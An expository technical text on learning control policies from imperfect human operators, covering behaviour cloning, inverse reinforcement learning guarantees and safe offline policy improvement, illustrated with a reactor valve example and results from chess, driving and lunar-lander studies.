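Taking the most frequent action can also make the copy worse than the operator. Suppose two of the four settings are good and the operator picks each of them 30% of the time, but picks one bad setting 40% of the time. The operator picks a good setting 60% of the time, while the copy always picks the bad one. The log-loss guarantee in the previous section applies to a copy that reproduces the operator's probabilities, so an engineer who switches to the most frequent action gives up that guarantee for a possible improvement.

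A copy that takes the operator's most frequent action in each state is especially likely to lose rare actions. Suppose the operator cools the reactor in pulses, opening the coolant valve on 30% of steps, and the recorded state does not include the time since the last pulse. The most frequent action is to leave the valve closed, so the copy never cools the reactor. Camacho and Brazdil had a similar imbalance in their flight data, where samples with no change to the controls outnumbered those with a change by 36 to 1. They corrected it by training on equal numbers of each, then used a second model to decide the size of the change.

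The operator's errors can also raise the score by accident. Michie describes a version of pole balancing that mainly rewards moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. The copy kept the pole steadier than the human did, but it scored poorly because it made fewer of the large errors and corrections that had carried the human's cart across the middle.

### Formal conditions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, a different group from the one that studied action chunks, use the word *transcendence* for a model that outperforms every operator in its training data. They consider k operators who contribute equally in every state. With unlimited data and no restriction on the policy class, ordinary training produces the average of their policies:

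copy(a | s) = (1/k) × (operator₁(a | s) + … + operator_k(a | s)).

Each decision is scored separately, so the copy's expected score is the average of the operators' scores and can never exceed the best operator's. If two operators are right 70% and 60% of the time, their copy is right 65% of the time.

The copy can do better if it favours its more probable actions. Engineers control this with a *temperature* τ. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example with one good valve setting, the copy is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.25. As τ approaches zero, the copy always takes the most frequent action.

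Zhang and colleagues proved that the copy outperforms every operator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the copy that takes the most frequent action does. They then gave two cases in which this holds:

- A single operator acts optimally except that, with some fixed probability below 1, they choose an action completely at random. The valve operator fits this description, with a random choice 40% of the time.
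- Several operators each act optimally in their own part of the state space and completely at random elsewhere. The test has to include states from at least two of these parts.

The proofs score each decision separately, in states drawn from a fixed distribution. In control, an action also changes which states come next, so a performance floor requires a different condition. Let V(s) be the average score the operator earns from state s to the end of the run. Let Q(s, a) be the average if the operator takes action a first and then continues as usual. Both also depend on the number of steps left. Then

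J(copy) − J(operator) = average over the copy's runs of the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) at each step.

This is the *performance difference lemma*, which also inspired the way Zhang and colleagues measured improvement in chess. If the copy's action is at least as good as the operator's average choice in every state the copy reaches, the copy meets the floor with no slack. For the reactor, an average gain of 0.05 points per step would raise the return from 70 to 80. Recordings without scores are not enough to check whether the condition holds. Compounding errors can also take the copy to states for which the operator left no useful example.

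### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from a database of about a billion online chess games. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, using only the moves and results. They then estimated each model's rating from 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games by the weakest model and compared its moves at low temperature with those at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the gain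 came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the copy was avoiding occasional blunders.

The researchers suspect that the third model failed because its players' errors were too similar. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 varied less than those in the other two datasets. But stronger players may also agree more often because they have found the right move, so this measurement does not establish why the model failed.

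Chess suits this kind of averaging unusually well because its actions are discrete, its rules are fixed, and the number of recorded games is enormous. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A copy that takes the most frequent action works only if the operators chose the better action most often.

### Groups of operators

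Combining several operators' decisions can cancel some errors that would be systematic in one person. Suppose three reactor operators each have fixed habits about whether to open a valve, and each is right in 80% of states. More recordings from any one of them would not correct that operator's errors. A majority vote is right in about 90% of states if their errors are independent, but in only 80% if they all learned from the same instructor and go wrong in the same states.

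Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar case with five experts who sorted inputs into ten classes. Each expert applied a fixed, slightly distorted version of the true rule. A copy trained on all five outperformed the best of them when the distortions were large enough and the temperature was low.

Training normally gives each example equal weight, regardless of which operator supplied it. An operator who supplies 60% of the examples in a state therefore determines the most frequent action there if they always act the same way. Hiring two more operators would not correct that person's habits in the copy unless the engineer also balanced the data.

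A copy trained on operators with different strengths can control better than any of them. Suppose one operator is always right during start-ups and another during shutdowns, and each picks randomly among four valve settings in the other phase. If the two phases have equally many decisions, each operator is right 62.5% of the time overall. With equal data from both operators in both phases, a sampling copy is also right 62.5% of the time, but a copy that takes the most frequent action is always right. If each operator handles only the phase they are good at, even the sampling copy is always right, because the records contain no random choices.

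*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Cancelling the valve operator's slips is denoising, and following the right operator in each phase is selection. In tests with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model outperform its sources.

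Experience with early copies suggests caution about mixing examples from different operators. Michie reports that Urbančič and Bratko concluded that the best copies in all four types of task came from a single person's examples. Sammut's pilots show why mixing can fail. A pilot can hold a plane's altitude by adjusting either the throttle or the elevators. Although each style works on its own, a copy that learns each control separately from a mixture of both could make both corrections at once, or neither.

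### Weighting demonstrations by quality

If some demonstrations are better than others, an engineer can give them more influence, most simply by discarding the poor ones. Suc and Bratko report, however, that in the crane experiments the recordings of slower, more cautious operators were by far the most useful for training trees. The fastest operators let the load swing widely and then stopped the swing with precise timing, which the trees failed to reproduce.

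Discarding data also reduces coverage, and the cup-stacking policy trained only on the shortest demonstrations failed in most trials. A softer method keeps every example but gives it a weight w, and chooses the policy that maximises

sum over examples of w × log policy(a | s).

In each state, an action's probability then becomes its share of the total weight. Suppose a night operator always opens the reactor's valve late and supplies 70% of the start-ups, while a day operator always opens it on time and supplies 30%. Without weights, opening the valve late is the most frequent action. The copy switches to the day operator's timing only if each of the day operator's examples counts more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much as each of the night operator's. Weights of 0.9 for the day operator and 0.3 for the night operator are enough, but 0.8 and 0.4 are not, even though the better operator still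 has the higher weight.

The best weights depend on how often each operator is right. When there are two possible actions and the operators have fixed habits that go wrong independently, the ideal weight for an operator who is right in a share p of states is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one operator is right in 90% of states and two others in 60%. A simple majority vote is right in only 79% of states, worse than the best operator alone. The ideal weights are about 2.2 for the best operator and 0.4 for each of the others, so at least six operators like the weaker two would have to agree to overrule the best one. Using these weights requires knowing the success rates or estimating them from evidence other than the votes.

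*Confidence-aware imitation* weights each example by an estimate of its quality. In a 2019 method by Yueh-Hua Wu and colleagues, this estimate is the probability that the example comes from an optimal policy. Someone supplies the probability for part of the data, and a classifier estimates it for the rest. A 2021 method by Songyuan Zhang and colleagues adjusts the weights during training according to whether the learned model ranks a small set of demonstrations correctly, so it needs some demonstrations whose relative quality is known.

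Runs could also be weighted by score, but scores reflect luck as well as skill. A reactor start-up may score well because the feed was unusually clean. Weighting by score could also favour runs that breached the temperature limit, because the score does not account for breaches.

Mark Beliaev and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no quality labels, only a record of who gave each demonstration. It estimates how skilled each operator is in different states while it learns the policy, and it models less skilled operators' actions as more random. This assumption could fail in a plant where most operators share a bad habit, because the method could rate their consistency as skill and give less weight to the one operator who acts correctly.

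## What can be guaranteed when the operator's goal has to be inferred?

A cloned policy learns the operators' actions but not the reasons for them, however an engineer weights the demonstrations. An alternative is to infer the operator's goal from the recordings and train a controller to achieve it, without necessarily copying the operator's actions. If a reactor operator keeps overshooting the heating curve and correcting back towards it, the goal is probably to follow the curve. A controller trained for that goal need not copy the overshoot.

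A *reward function* assigns a score to every state. *Reinforcement learning* uses a known reward function to search for a policy with a high return. When the reward function is unknown, *inverse reinforcement learning* infers one that would explain recorded behaviour. The learner then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well under the inferred function. This step requires a model of the machine, a simulator, or practice on the machine itself.

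Infinitely many reward functions can explain the same recordings of an operator, including one that scores every state zero, which makes any behaviour optimal. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) cites proofs that behaviour alone cannot identify the right reward function, whether or not the operator is optimal. A guarantee can avoid this problem by holding for every reward function of a given form.

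### Matching the operator's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the score in each state is a weighted sum of k known *features*. In driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one and which lane it is in. The engineers have to list the features, but they do not need to know the weights w₁ to w_k. Let μ₁ to μ_k be the average totals of the features over a run. Then

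J(policy) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_kμ_k.

If the learner's feature totals equal the operator's, their returns are equal for any feature weights. If the two sets of totals are at most ε apart and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. The proof doesn't require the operator to be optimal or the inferred reward function to be correct.

The algorithm finds such a learner by building a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the operator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Once the margin has shrunk to ε, some policy on the list performs within ε of the operator, whatever the true weights are. An engineer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each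 run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the operator's.

The operator's totals are themselves estimates from m recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng count later steps slightly less, multiplying the score at step t by γ^t with γ just below 1, so a run behaves roughly as if it had 1/(1 − γ) steps. For features between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ).

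Here ε(1 − γ) is the slack as a share of the highest possible return. With two features, a slack of 3% and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 19,500 runs. Much of that number comes from loose steps in the proof. If the learner could match the estimated totals exactly, the same statistical argument would give about 2,400 runs. Neither number depends on how many states the machine has or how complicated the operator's policy is.

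Far fewer runs can be enough in practice. On a simulated grid with 64 features, where the operator was an optimal program, the learner approached the operator's score after only a few recorded runs. Three simple copying methods needed far more runs to come as close, or never did.

Abbeel and Ng also built a driving simulator, in which one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in that demonstration and 0.133 for the learner, so the learner drove slightly worse than its operator by normal standards. Matching the totals keeps the learner from performing much worse or much better than the operator.

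### Features with a known direction

Engineers often know more than which features matter. They may also know that more of a feature is better, other things being equal. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use this knowledge to remove the upper limit. They treat learning as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The opponent tries to make the learner look as bad as possible relative to the operator. If v* is the learner's lead under the best policy and the worst weights for it, then with high probability

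J(learner) ≥ J(operator) + v* − ε.

The lead v* is never negative. The minimax theorem implies that v* is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which scores at least as high as the operator.

Suppose the reactor is in normal production and the two features that matter are throughput and temperature margin, which is how far the temperature stays below its limit. Each is averaged over a run on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that no policy offers a better combination of the two than some mix of a fast policy and a cautious one.

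| Policy | Throughput | Temperature margin |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fast in half of runs, cautious in the other half | 0.70 | 0.60 |

*An invented example of the game.*

The fast policy does worse than the operator if only temperature margin counts, and the cautious one does worse if only throughput counts. The even mix scores 0.10 higher than the operator on both features, so its advantage is 0.10 for every weighting. Any other mix has a smaller advantage on one of the features. Feature matching would instead target the operator's 0.60 and 0.50. If the operator achieved 0.70 and 0.60, v* would be zero and the game would guarantee only that the learned controller does as well as the operator.

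The lead is an average over runs. In the half of runs that use the fast policy, the temperature margin is 0.40, smaller than the operator's. A plant manager who wants a single policy could use one of the two, since at least one must meet the floor for the true weights, but would have to know something about the weights to tell which.

Syed and Schapire compared both methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

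| Demonstration | Operator | Feature matching | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Slow driver who aims for cars and grass | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-roads per second | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-roads per second | Medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |
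| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |

*Results from Syed and Schapire.*

The learner drove as well without any demonstration as it did with the bad driver's, so its improvement over that driver came from what the engineers knew about the features. The fast driver's demonstration did affect its driving, because the learner had to keep up with that driver's speed, even though this caused some collisions.

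If the engineers are unsure whether more of a feature is better, they can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the operator. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) describes both methods as a search for the policy with the best worst-case result over a class of possible costs. A larger class is more likely to contain the true cost, but it leaves less room for a guaranteed improvement.

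### Beating every demonstration

Feature matching and the game both compare the learner with the operator's average. If some runs are excellent and others poor, a learner can beat the average and still do much worse than the good runs. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aim to beat every demonstration on every feature. Their features are quantities to minimize, such as energy or time. If a learner's total on every feature is no higher than a demonstration's, its weighted sum of those totals is no higher either, for any non-negative weights. This holds even if the operator weighted the features differently in each demonstration.

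Often no policy can beat every demonstration, so Ziebart and colleagues minimise the shortfall, which they call *subdominance*. For one feature and one demonstration, it is

max(0, α × (learner's total − demonstration's total) + 1).

The shortfall is zero once the learner is better than the demonstration by a margin of 1/α. Suppose a demonstration uses 10 units of energy and α is 0.5, so the margin is 2 units. A learner that uses 7 units has no shortfall, one that uses 9 has a shortfall of 0.5, and one that uses 12 has a shortfall of 2. Training chooses α for each feature along with the weights that determine the learner's behaviour. The learner can easily beat poor demonstrations by the full margin, and they then stop affecting the result.

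The demonstrations that affect the learner are those it fails to beat by more than the margin on at least one feature. Their number gives a guarantee about new demonstrations from the same source. If they make up 40 of 200 training demonstrations, the learner will match or beat at least 80% of new ones on every feature, on average over possible training sets.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on recordings of 20 people, who each moved a computer cursor to a circular target 300 times. The six cost features were the squared position, speed and acceleration of the cursor, both along the line to the target and across it. On test data, the learner matched or beat 78% of the human movements on all six features. *Maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a run becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, matched or beat 50%, and at best 72% after the researchers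 removed the slowest movements from its training data. Maximum entropy did better than the learner when they removed 70% or more of the training data for both methods but kept the full test data. The task was simple, with a known response to every action.

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) connect subdominance with the idea that people often settle for acceptable results rather than the best possible ones. An operator may be content with any landing that avoids a crash, however jerky. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the operator's standards. If, on every feature, the learner's cost is no higher than a demonstration's, the learner meets any standard that the demonstration met, provided the standard depends only on those features and lower costs are always better.

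The method trains the policy directly to reduce subdominance, without first inferring a reward function. One version compares short sections of runs, so a good approach can still influence the learner even if the landing was poor.

Non-expert players demonstrated a simulated lunar lander game using a game controller. They averaged 173 points, with runs from −419 to 303. A learner that practised in the simulator and compared whole runs averaged 193. Four other versions of the method averaged between −487 and 6, and five competing methods averaged between −569 and −75. Each method's average comes from only three training runs on one game, so the results are weak evidence that the successful version would also beat human operators elsewhere.

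### Learning from ranked demonstrations

If someone can say which demonstrations are better, the learner can infer what distinguishes them. In T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), an earlier method from the same research group as Brown and colleagues, a person ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network then learns a score for each state, so that better runs get higher totals. For two runs with totals A and B, the model's probability that the second is better is

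exp(B) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

If T-REX's network gives one demonstration a total score of 3 and another a total of 5, the modelled probability that the second is ranked higher is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the given rankings as likely as possible, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with a high total score. If the reactor's better start-ups followed the heating curve more closely, the learned score may keep rising for runs that follow it more closely than any demonstration did. Brown and colleagues report that T-REX typically performs significantly better than the best demonstration in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

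Comparisons also make the reward function less ambiguous, because each one rules out the weights that would reverse its ranking. If comparisons cut the space of weights at random, each would halve what remains, so seven would remove 99%. Real comparisons are less informative, since many of them rule out mostly the same weights.

Brown and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for a learner with an inferred reward function to outperform its operator. For a run of H steps without discounting, and a learner that finds the best policy for the inferred function, it becomes

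J(best) − J(operator) > 2H × (largest error in the inferred score of any state).

On the reactor's 200-step start-up task, the best policy averages 95 points and the operator 70. The learner is guaranteed to beat the operator if the inferred score for each step is always off by less than 0.0625 points, an eighth of the most a step can earn. For an operator who averages 92, the error has to stay below 0.0075. A poor operator is therefore easier to beat, as long as their demonstrations still reveal the goal. An engineer cannot check the condition from recordings, because both the best policy's return and the error in the inferred score depend on the unknown reward function.

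Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and people make mistakes when runs are similar. Brown and colleagues' D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) produces the rankings automatically. It clones the operator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks noisier runs lower. T-REX then learns from these rankings. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrations.

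D-REX assumes that the clone is better than random and that more noise always makes it worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that the second assumption may fail in more complex tasks. One reason is that the operator's errors can be systematic. If the reactor's operator always opens the valve too late, a slightly noisy clone will sometimes open it earlier by chance and score better. D-REX would still rank those runs lower and could learn that opening late is part of the goal.

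A learner that optimizes a single inferred score can also perform badly on whatever the score leaves out. When Shah and colleagues trained T-REX to balance a pole on a cart, it averaged 199 points, compared with 116 for the demonstrations, but it moved the cart much further from side to side. It matched or beat a demonstration on every cost feature only 4% as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did.

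### Bounding the loss under an unknown reward

Instead of settling on one reward function, a learner can consider many plausible ones and check how badly it would do under each. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a bound. They assume that the operator picks each action with probability proportional to

exp(c × Q*(s, a)).

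Here Q*(s, a) is the highest expected score from state s onward if the operator first takes action a, under a given reward function. The constant c represents how reliably the operator picks good actions. Under this model, the recordings make some reward functions more probable than others. The method samples many reward functions according to these probabilities, then calculates the learner's loss against the best policy for each one. The absolute values of the feature weights add up to 1, because otherwise rescaling the scores would change the loss.

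With 1,000 independent draws of the reward function, the 961st smallest loss is, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the learner's loss under at least 95% of the probable reward functions. If that bound is 6 points, the learner is probably no more than 6 points below the best policy under at least 95% of those functions, and therefore no more than 6 points below the operator.

Unlike the 1 − δ in earlier guarantees, this confidence level covers only the sampling of reward functions, so a longer computation can raise it without new demonstrations. The 95% share of reward functions reflects uncertainty about the operator's goal, and both figures depend on the assumed model of the operator.

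Brown and Niekum compared their sampled bound with a simpler one, the largest difference between the operator's and the learner's totals on any feature. The simpler bound limits how much worse the learner can perform than the operator, but it limits the loss relative to the best policy only if the operator is optimal. In grid navigation and simulated driving, their sampled bound was tighter and more accurate.

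In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), Brown and Niekum suggest how a hospital could use such bounds with a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Staff could demonstrate a lift for a patient with a back injury and check whether the robot's factory policy was good enough. If not, the robot could look for a policy with a better bound and ask for more demonstrations until the bound was acceptable. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this way of deciding when a robot has enough demonstrations.

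### Features missing from the list

All these guarantees cover only the features that the engineers listed or a network learned. Suppose the reactor's true score is 0.4 × throughput + 0.4 × temperature margin + 0.2 × pressure margin, but the engineers didn't list pressure margin. The operator keeps the pressure margin at 0.9 and scores 0.62. The learner's even mix of fast and cautious policies beats the operator on both listed features, but it lets the pressure margin fall to 0.2 and scores only 0.56.

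Leaving out features that have little effect on the score weakens the floor without removing it. Syed and Schapire increase the slack by twice the largest error per step, multiplied by the effective number of steps. If the missing features can change the reactor's score by at most 0.02 points per step, the slack for a 200-step run grows by 8 points, for example from 3 to 11. If the largest possible effect of the missing features is unknown, there is no floor.

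A longer list of features makes omissions less likely, and a list with a separate feature for every state can represent any reward function that depends only on the state. But with 1,000 states, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 24 million recorded runs for a slack of 3%. Engineers would also seldom know whether more time in a particular state was good or bad, so they would lose the advantage of the game, which depends on that knowledge.

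Shah and colleagues trained a network to learn three cost features from judgements about which demonstrations were better. When the operators were programs, this gave the best result of any method on a simulated walking robot, scoring 2,592 points against 891 for the demonstrations. On the lunar lander, it averaged −269 with a program's demonstrations and −487 with the human players'.

### Habits that look like goals

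A learner can also misinterpret the features that are on the list. For example, the Texas City operators habitually kept the liquid level high, and someone who knew nothing about distillation could reasonably conclude that a high level was part of the goal.

With feature matching, the floor still holds despite this mistake. The learner would keep the level as high as the operators did, run the same risk, and do about as well as they did under the true score. A learner that maximises an inferred reward function has no such floor. If the function rewards a high level, the learner may fill the tower higher and more consistently than any operator. In the game, engineers who knew that a level close to the procedure's 50% was better could list closeness to 50% as a feature. The learner could then correct the habit even though the demonstrations did not show how.

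More data can make a wrong inference worse if the operator errs systematically, because Brown and Niekum's model allows only for random errors. Suppose the reactor's operator opens the valve late ten times out of ten. One candidate reward function makes late opening better by 1 point, and another makes early opening better by the same amount. With c = 1 in the model, each late opening multiplies the odds in favour of the first function by about 2.7, so after ten the odds are about 22,000 to 1. If late opening is a mistake, the method will still report a small loss with high confidence for a learner that repeats it.

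An engineer could add the operator's biases to the model, but Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, in general, no method can automatically choose the right model of a person's errors without strong assumptions. For example, the same actions could come from a competent operator who wants a high liquid level or a mistaken one who wants a safe start-up. Telling which is right requires evidence from outside the recordings, such as an engineer's knowledge of the plant or the results of past runs. A later section covers the further problems of inferring a hard limit, such as a maximum temperature.

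### Operators of unequal skill

Other operators can provide some of that evidence if they make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone can state a limit on how far each operator falls below the best policy. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every operator stays within their limit. Suppose the day operator at the reactor is known to be within 10 points of the best policy. A reward function under which the day operator would lose 25 points cannot be right, however well it explains the night operator's actions.

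Each additional operator can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that the remaining functions can all be close to functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if no operator is near-optimal. For this to happen, every seriously wrong reward function must make at least one operator's suboptimality exceed its stated limit. The operators therefore need to cover enough different situations together, and the limits have to be fairly tight.

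The researchers tested this with simulated operators on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves a traveller to another square. Every operator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. The researchers measured error as how far the truly best policy was from optimal under the inferred reward function, with zero being ideal. Going from one operator to 20 reduced this error from 0.389 to 0.043, but with maximum entropy it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Nineteen of the 20 operators ignored any given portal, and a method that selects the most likely explanation tends to give high scores to common behaviour.

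In a second test, each new operator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. Maximum entropy then improved from 0.594 to 0.330, and the new method from 0.428 to 0.002.

*Imitating the Imperfect* describes another approach that infers the operators' different levels of expertise from the data and needs neither extensive human rankings nor D-REX's assumption about noise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' method needs someone to supply the limits. If the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking the learner's performance.

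Generous limits exclude few reward functions, but limits that are too strict can exclude the true one. If every operator at the plant loses 20 points by opening the valve late, but management believes they are all within 5 points of the best policy, the true reward function is ruled out. Recording more operators from the same plant would not restore it.

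## Can a learner improve on plant records without risking worse results?

A learner does not need to infer the operator's goal when the plant already logs how well each run went. An engineer can use recorded temperatures, valve positions and product quality to score every step, then look for a policy that would score higher. However, a failed test of that policy on the plant can spoil the product or damage the equipment.

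*Offline reinforcement learning* looks for a better policy using only recorded states, actions, scores and next states. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) explains its appeal for plant start-ups and changes of product. These jobs rely on a few experienced operators, many of whom are retiring, and some plants have plenty of logs but no accurate model.

A learner can use the scores to find that the day operator's on-time valve openings work better than the night operator's late ones, even if the late ones are more common. But if every operator opens the valve late, the records contain no on-time openings to compare them with.

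### Why rarely tried actions look too good

A common method estimates the value of each action in each state, meaning the expected score from there to the end of the run if the best actions follow. It builds each estimate on those for the next state:

value(state, action) = score + γ × highest value of any action in the next state.

As before, γ makes later steps count slightly less.

Choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose four valve settings are all truly worth 70 points, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20, and the records contain four examples of each setting. Each setting's average is typically off by about 10 points, and the highest of the four averages is typically about 80. The formula carries this overestimate back to earlier states, where choosing the highest estimate again can increase it.

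Actions with no examples cause more trouble. A neural network still assigns them a value, and Durkin and colleagues explain that the learned policy can end up choosing actions for value they do not have. A learner that could practise would try the action, score badly and correct the estimate, but an offline learner has only the records, so the error stays.

Laroche and colleagues saw the consequences on a simulated 5 × 5 grid, where the operator was a program that averaged 0.4 and the best policy averaged 0.6. The operator took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained only one or two examples of them. Ordinary offline learning beat the operator on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, and more data did not reliably help.

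Many methods therefore keep the learner close to the recorded actions. One of the best known, *implicit Q-learning*, never evaluates actions missing from the records. It estimates what the better recorded actions achieve in each state, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did well by that standard. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues caution in *More for Less* (2023) that general offline methods are often designed without regard to whether the new policy reliably improves on the old one.

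### Testing a new policy on old runs

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a test that a new policy must pass before it replaces the old one. The engineer trains the new policy on some of the records and uses the rest to estimate its return. The old policy stays in place unless a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return exceeds a required level, such as the operator's average return.

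The estimate relies on *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

learner's probability of the recorded action / operator's probability of that action.

Suppose the learner always takes the same action in a given state, and the operator takes that action 95% of the time. A 200-step start-up counts only if the operator agreed with the learner at every step, which happens in about one start-up in 28,500. The estimate would then depend on a few runs with very large weights. If the learner changes only one decision per start-up, to something the operator did 20% of the time, one run in five counts and each has a weight of 5. The test is therefore much better suited to small changes than to new policies.

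Laroche and colleagues note that the test needs no model of the machine and works even with infinitely many states. They also cite a 2017 result that the data it requires grow exponentially with the horizon. In their grid experiment, the test was nearly safe but yielded only cautious improvements on small datasets. Its best results came with δ = 0.9, a much looser setting than the 0.05 or 0.1 appropriate for a plant.

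The strength of the safety guarantee also depends on how the engineer computes the lower bound. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines an algorithm as safe only if its chance of proposing a policy below the required return is at most δ, no matter how the engineer tunes it. Bounds from a t-test or from repeatedly resampling the data are approximate, so algorithms that use them are only "semi-safe".

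*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a resampling bound of this type to update a driving policy repeatedly. Each policy that passes the test becomes the baseline for the next round. The test compares a lower bound on the new policy's return with an estimate of the current policy's return, which has its own error. Repeating the test also raises the risk of approving a worse policy at some point. If each of 20 rounds had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such approval would be 64%.

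### Changing only well-documented actions

Another approach builds the guarantee into the search for a policy. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow consider every model of the machine consistent with the records and look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the operator. Keeping the operator's policy gives zero improvement under every model, so the best policy by this standard cannot be worse than the operator. However, finding that policy exactly is computationally intractable in general.

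Laroche and colleagues' method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), is easier to compute. It counts how often each action appears in each state and builds a model of the machine from the recorded frequencies. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the learner takes it exactly as often as the operator did. The remaining probability goes to whichever action has the highest value in the model among those that appear at least N times. SPIBB repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

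| Valve setting | Estimated value | At least N examples? | Operator's probability | Learner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| C | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| D | 4 | No | 20% | 20% |

*One step of SPIBB, using an example from Laroche and colleagues applied here to valve settings.*

Setting D has the highest estimate, but there are too few examples to trust that estimate, so the learner uses D no more often than the operator did. The learner also keeps setting A, even though it looks worst. If A is an occasional slip, SPIBB reproduces it, whereas a copy of the operator that always took the most frequent action would not. A looser version of SPIBB drops A and gives its 10% to C. This version did better in most of the experiments but has no guarantee.

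For the stricter version, Laroche and colleagues proved a performance floor that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has a slack of

ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) × √((2 / N) × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − estimated gain.

Here V is the largest possible size of a return, |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The estimated gain is the learner's return minus the operator's, both calculated in the model. It is never negative, because SPIBB can choose the operator's policy. If the estimated gain is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

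The first term accounts for errors in the model. With N examples of an action, the recorded frequencies of the next states are probably close to the true probabilities. The model's estimate of either policy's return is then off by at most half the first term. In the worst case, the estimate is too high by that amount for the learner and too low by that amount for the operator, so the two errors add up to the whole term.

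This argument also holds when some actions are rare. The proof treats any rare actions that follow a well-documented action as part of that action's outcome. The learner takes these rare actions with the same probabilities as the operator, so the operator's runs already contain examples of how they turn out.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the state contains everything that affects what happens next.
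- The records come from the same operator whose policy the learner falls back on.
- The engineer knows the probability with which the operator takes each action.

Human operators cannot supply those probabilities, so an engineer has to estimate them from the records. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for this case when the number of states is finite.

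### How many examples does the guarantee need?

Leaving out the estimated gain, we can solve the formula for the number of examples:

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ).

Suppose a plant has 50 states and 4 actions, with V = 1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, which gives about 20 effective steps. For a slack of 0.1, or a tenth of the largest return, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is about 43. SPIBB therefore needs about 55 million examples of an action in a state before the learner can change how often it takes that action there. A controller that acted once a minute would need more than a century to collect them, even if it repeated that action in that state the whole time.

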